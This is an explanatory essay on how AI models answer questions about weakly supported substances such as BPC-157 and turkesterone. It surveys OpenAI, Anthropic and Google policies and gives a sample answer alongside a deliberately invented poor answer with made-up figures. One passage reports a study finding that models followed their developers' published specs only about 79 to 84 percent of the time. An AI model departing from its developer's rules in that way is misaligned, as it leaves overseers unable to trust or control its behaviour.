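The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version, which rests on five values, on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of the values apply directly when evidence is thin. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,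 choose and act for themselves. A model following both would tell a user that the human evidence on BPC-157 is very poor and leave the decision to them.

A model can leave the decision to the user and still give advice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, takes this to mean that the AI should warn people about a bad idea and then let them go ahead. On that reading, a model may advise against taking a substance, but it may not leave out the rat studies on the grounds that the user is better off not knowing about them.

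An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2025, listed expressing uncertainty and giving people what they need to make informed decisions among the ways to limit the damage when a model is wrong (OpenAI, 2025). According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which context can override. It also included an instruction to provide information without giving regulated advice.

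OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions about how much BPC-157 to take, which assume that the drug works. The same notes show that in March 2026 OpenAI advertised a model with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A model trained to be brief might also drop necessary caveats, such as the number of people studied.

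The usage policies are a separate document that binds OpenAI's customers. Their rule on medical advice has changed. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the older wording, which barred using the service for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bans "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. The ban clearly doesn't cover a runner who asks ChatGPT about their own tendon, but it probably does cover a telehealth company whose chatbot recommends peptides to individual customers, unless a doctor is involved.

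OpenAI also prohibits using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services" but doesn't define "illicit". BPC-157 is hard to classify under this rule because a research-use vial sold online is an unapproved drug, while HHS has said it will tolerate the same peptide from a licensed pharmacy on prescription.

Since November 24, developers have also been able to use versions of OpenAI's models that search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Searching that index could keep many sellers' pages out of an answer, but it wouldn't remove the journal articles from Zagreb, so the model would still have to judge them.

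### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which puts more weight on judgment and character than on rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the properties that make up the constitution's idea of honesty. The constitution also says that when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, Claude should generally err on the side of that person's autonomy. Injecting BPC-157 comes close to fitting that description, but its legal status depends on where the vial came from.

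The constitution leaves detail on matters such as medical advice to supplementary guidelines that Anthropic says it may give Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the section on these guidelines is brief and abstract, and that their sources are unclear. His objection matters here because an outsider can't tell from the constitution whether Claude should help someone measure out a peptide.

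Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy treats medical guidance as a high-risk use. Companies offering it to consumers must have a qualified professional review the output and disclose that they use AI. The policy exempts wellness advice, such as advice on nutrition and exercise. Advice on taking BPC-157 for a torn tendon looks like medical guidance, while advice on a muscle-building supplement looks more like wellness advice, though the evidence for the supplement may be no better.

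Under Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, in wording from 2024, the model should avoid medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus and could cause serious harm. It should also not give instructions for buying illegal drugs. The first rule would exclude a claim that BPC-157 cures cancer. It is less useful against "BPC-157 may help tendons heal", which overstates the evidence without contradicting any consensus.

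None of these rules specifies how much weight to give a rat experiment, or what a model should do when most of the pages it finds belong to sellers. The rules can also conflict when someone who has already decided to inject a substance asks for help preparing it. Respecting that choice is a reason to help, while minimizing harm could be a reason to help or to refuse. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have had little independent guidance on writing such documents and lists eight open problems.

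Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for model behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' documents and found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse on regulated advice. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed Anthropic's 84 percent of the time. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models behave.

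### An answer on BPC-157

Here is one possible answer to "Does BPC-157 heal tendon injuries?", written to report the evidence without telling the user what to do:

> Nobody has shown that BPC-157 heals tendon injuries in people, and it is very uncertain whether it does. The three human studies in medical journals covered about 30 people, had no comparison groups and didn't test it on torn tendons. Cut tendons healed faster in rats, but most of the animal research comes from one laboratory, whose leader has held patents on the drug. Researchers think it makes blood vessels grow, but nobody has confirmed this in people, and extra vessels don't necessarily repair a tendon. The human studies were too small and too short to rule out serious harm, including any effect on cancer. A vial bought online may contain the wrong amount, bacteria or no peptide at all. As of December 2026, no country has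 approved BPC-157. The US health department says it won't act against licensed pharmacies that prepare it on prescription, but this isn't evidence that it works. Exercise programs and, for some tears, surgery are much better tested, so it's worth finding out what is wrong with the tendon. A placebo-controlled trial in people with tendon injuries could change this answer in either direction.

The verdict comes first because some people will read nothing else. "Very uncertain" is the standard wording for evidence this weak.

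The second sentence gives the reason for the verdict in a form the user can check. It includes the words "in medical journals" because the placebo-controlled colitis trial appeared only as a meeting abstract, and the sentence would be false without them.

The sentence on animals puts "rats" in the same clause as "healed faster", so the result is hard to quote without the species. The answer mentions the laboratory and the patents because both are reasons to want independent confirmation.

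The mechanism is optional. The answer includes it, after the human evidence, because anyone who has read about BPC-157 has probably seen the claim about blood vessels.

"Too small and too short to rule out serious harm" replaces the more common "no serious side effects reported", which many readers would take to mean the drug is safe. The warning about vials is separate because a contaminated product can injure someone even if BPC-157 itself is harmless.

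The sentence about legal status includes a date because the rules have changed repeatedly since 2023. Its last clause is there because people may take official tolerance as a sign that the drug works.

The alternatives have to be held to the same standard as the peptide. In 2022, Ståle Myhrvold and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a trial that assigned 554 patients with a torn Achilles tendon to surgery or nonsurgical treatment. After a year the groups functioned about equally well, but the tendon had torn again in 6.2 percent of patients treated without surgery and 0.6 percent of those who had surgery. BPC-157 has far less evidence behind it for torn tendons. The evidence on exercise is weaker than many people assume. In 2021, Arco van der Vlist and colleagues pooled 29 trials of treatments for painful Achilles tendons. Active treatments, including exercise,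 seemed to beat waiting after three months, but none of the trials was at low risk of bias. The answer therefore describes these options as "better tested" rather than "proven".

The user learns from the last sentence what news to look out for. The trial in people with hamstring strains would be relevant, but even a good result would leave some doubt, because a muscle strain isn't a tendon injury.

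The whole answer is about 200 words, which is long for a chat window. A model with room for only three sentences should keep the verdict, the number of people studied and the better-tested options.

### A poor answer to the same question

The left column of this table, read from top to bottom, is an invented answer that many people would find helpful. Its numbers are made up.

| Poor answer | What is wrong | Repair |
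|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 speeds tendon healing by 72 percent. | The species is missing, and the exact figure suggests that someone has measured the effect in people. | Say that cut tendons healed faster in rats. |
| More than 200 studies support its benefits. | A count of papers stands in for their quality. | Say how many people took part, and that most of the papers describe animals. |
| A leading peptide store explains that it works by sending more blood to the injury. | A seller is the source, and a proposed mechanism has become a fact. | Find the original experiment, or leave the sentence out. |
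| Most users notice a difference within two to three weeks. | This is false precision too, and sore tendons often improve without a drug. | Cut it. |
| It is well tolerated, but talk to your doctor before starting. | Missing data has become evidence of safety, and "before starting" assumes the decision is made. | Say that the studies couldn't rule out serious harm. |

Fixing one fault often leaves another. "In rats, BPC-157 speeds tendon healing by 72 percent" adds the missing species but still presents one experiment's result as a general rule. Referring the user to a doctor is reasonable, but it doesn't correct anything before it.

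### What each view would change

The four views would all accept most of the good answer. The table shows what each would do to it.

| View | Would add | Would cut | Would reword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the graded evidence and stop | "The certainty of this evidence is very low." | The mechanism, and perhaps the suggestion to get the tendon examined | Very little |
| Let users weigh the evidence | What injuries the rats had, what the researchers measured, and users' reports of benefit and harm | Nothing | "Much better tested" would come with the evidence for exercise and surgery, so users could compare |
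| Advise against use | "I'd advise you not to take it", straight after the verdict | Most of the detail about rats | The legal sentence, so that it couldn't pass for permission |
| Lower the risk | "Have you already started, and are you taking anything else?" | Nothing at first; much of the background for someone already injecting | The sentence about vials, to add that a certificate doesn't make one safe |

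Most of these changes are compatible. An answer can give the certainty rating, advise against use and ask whether the person has started. The first and third views conflict most clearly, because a strict grader thinks a recommendation needs facts about the person that the AI usually doesn't have. The second and third also differ on how much to say about the rat studies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasize people's own choices, which fits the second view best but also allows the advice in the third. Neither company's general principles settle how far an AI should go with the fourth. If an AI asks whether the person has started and the answer is yes, it still has to decide what to say. Giving warning signs and a place to get help is easy to defend, but giving a dose isn't, because nobody has established one.

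### Turkesterone

Turkesterone, an oral supplement sold for building muscle, raises the same problems. It is a steroid that comes mainly from *Ajuga turkestanica*, a Central Asian herb, and it belongs to the ecdysteroids, a family that insects use as molting hormones.

The animal evidence goes back to Soviet-era research in Uzbekistan. In *Comparative Experimental Investigation of the Anabolic Activity of Phytoecdysteroids and Steranabols* (2000), V. N. Syrov reported that turkesterone and related compounds helped rats gain weight and muscle, as a synthetic anabolic steroid did. In *Phytoecdysteroids Increase Protein Synthesis in Skeletal Muscle Cells* (2008), Jonathan Gorelick-Feldman and colleagues found that ecdysterone, a better-known relative of turkesterone, raised protein production in cultured muscle cells by up to 20 percent and strengthened rats' grip.

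The two best-known human trials also tested ecdysterone, and their results conflict. Colin Wilborn and colleagues (2006) divided 45 men who already lifted weights among ecdysterone, two other supplements and a placebo. After eight weeks, ecdysterone had made no difference to strength or body composition. Eduard Isenmann and colleagues (2019) followed 46 young men through ten weeks of strength training, and those who took ecdysterone gained more muscle and improved more on the bench press. But the capsules in that study contained only about 6 percent of the ecdysterone on the label, which makes a large effect harder to explain. Turkesterone has one more oxygen atom than ecdysterone, and the two may not act alike.

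An answer to "Does turkesterone build muscle?" could therefore be:

> Nobody has shown that turkesterone builds muscle in people, though rats gained muscle on it. Two small human trials tested a close chemical relative. One found extra muscle and strength, and the other found no benefit. The products are unreliable, and US companies can sell them without first showing that they work. Strength training, enough protein and creatine all have much better evidence.

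The answer should mention product quality because Pieter Cohen's team tested 57 sports supplements for five ingredients, including turkesterone, and many contained none of the ingredient on the label. A poor answer would call turkesterone "a natural compound that works as well as steroids", which repeats Syrov's result without saying that it came from rats.

Suppose researchers gave turkesterone to 15 men and a placebo to another 15, and both groups gained the same amount of muscle. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.1 kilograms worse than placebo to 1.1 kilograms better. In a 1996 trial by Shalender Bhasin and colleagues, men who trained and took testosterone gained about 6 kilograms of lean mass in ten weeks, compared with about 2 on placebo. The turkesterone trial would almost certainly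 have detected an effect that large, but it would miss a gain of half a kilogram over placebo about 85 percent of the time.

The first two sentences of the answer would become: "A small trial found that turkesterone didn't help men gain muscle. The result makes steroid-sized gains very unlikely but can't rule out a small benefit." The rat studies could be cut or moved to the end, because there would be direct evidence from people. Saying "turkesterone doesn't work" would still overstate the evidence.

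The disappointing trial would increase the certainty of the evidence. Reviewers would probably rate the evidence from a randomized trial this small as low certainty, one level above very low, so the standard wording would change from "it is very uncertain whether turkesterone builds muscle" to "turkesterone may make little or no difference".

The views differ less on turkesterone than on BPC-157, because turkesterone doesn't have to be injected and a user who is wrong about it may lose only money. A strict grader would add the certainty rating, and a supporter of user choice would describe both ecdysterone trials in more detail. Someone advising against use would say "I wouldn't spend money on it." A harm reducer would ask whether the person competes in a drug-tested sport, since a contaminated supplement could end a career. After the null trial, the advice not to buy turkesterone would be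 easier to defend, and the supporter of user choice would have to put that trial ahead of the rat studies.
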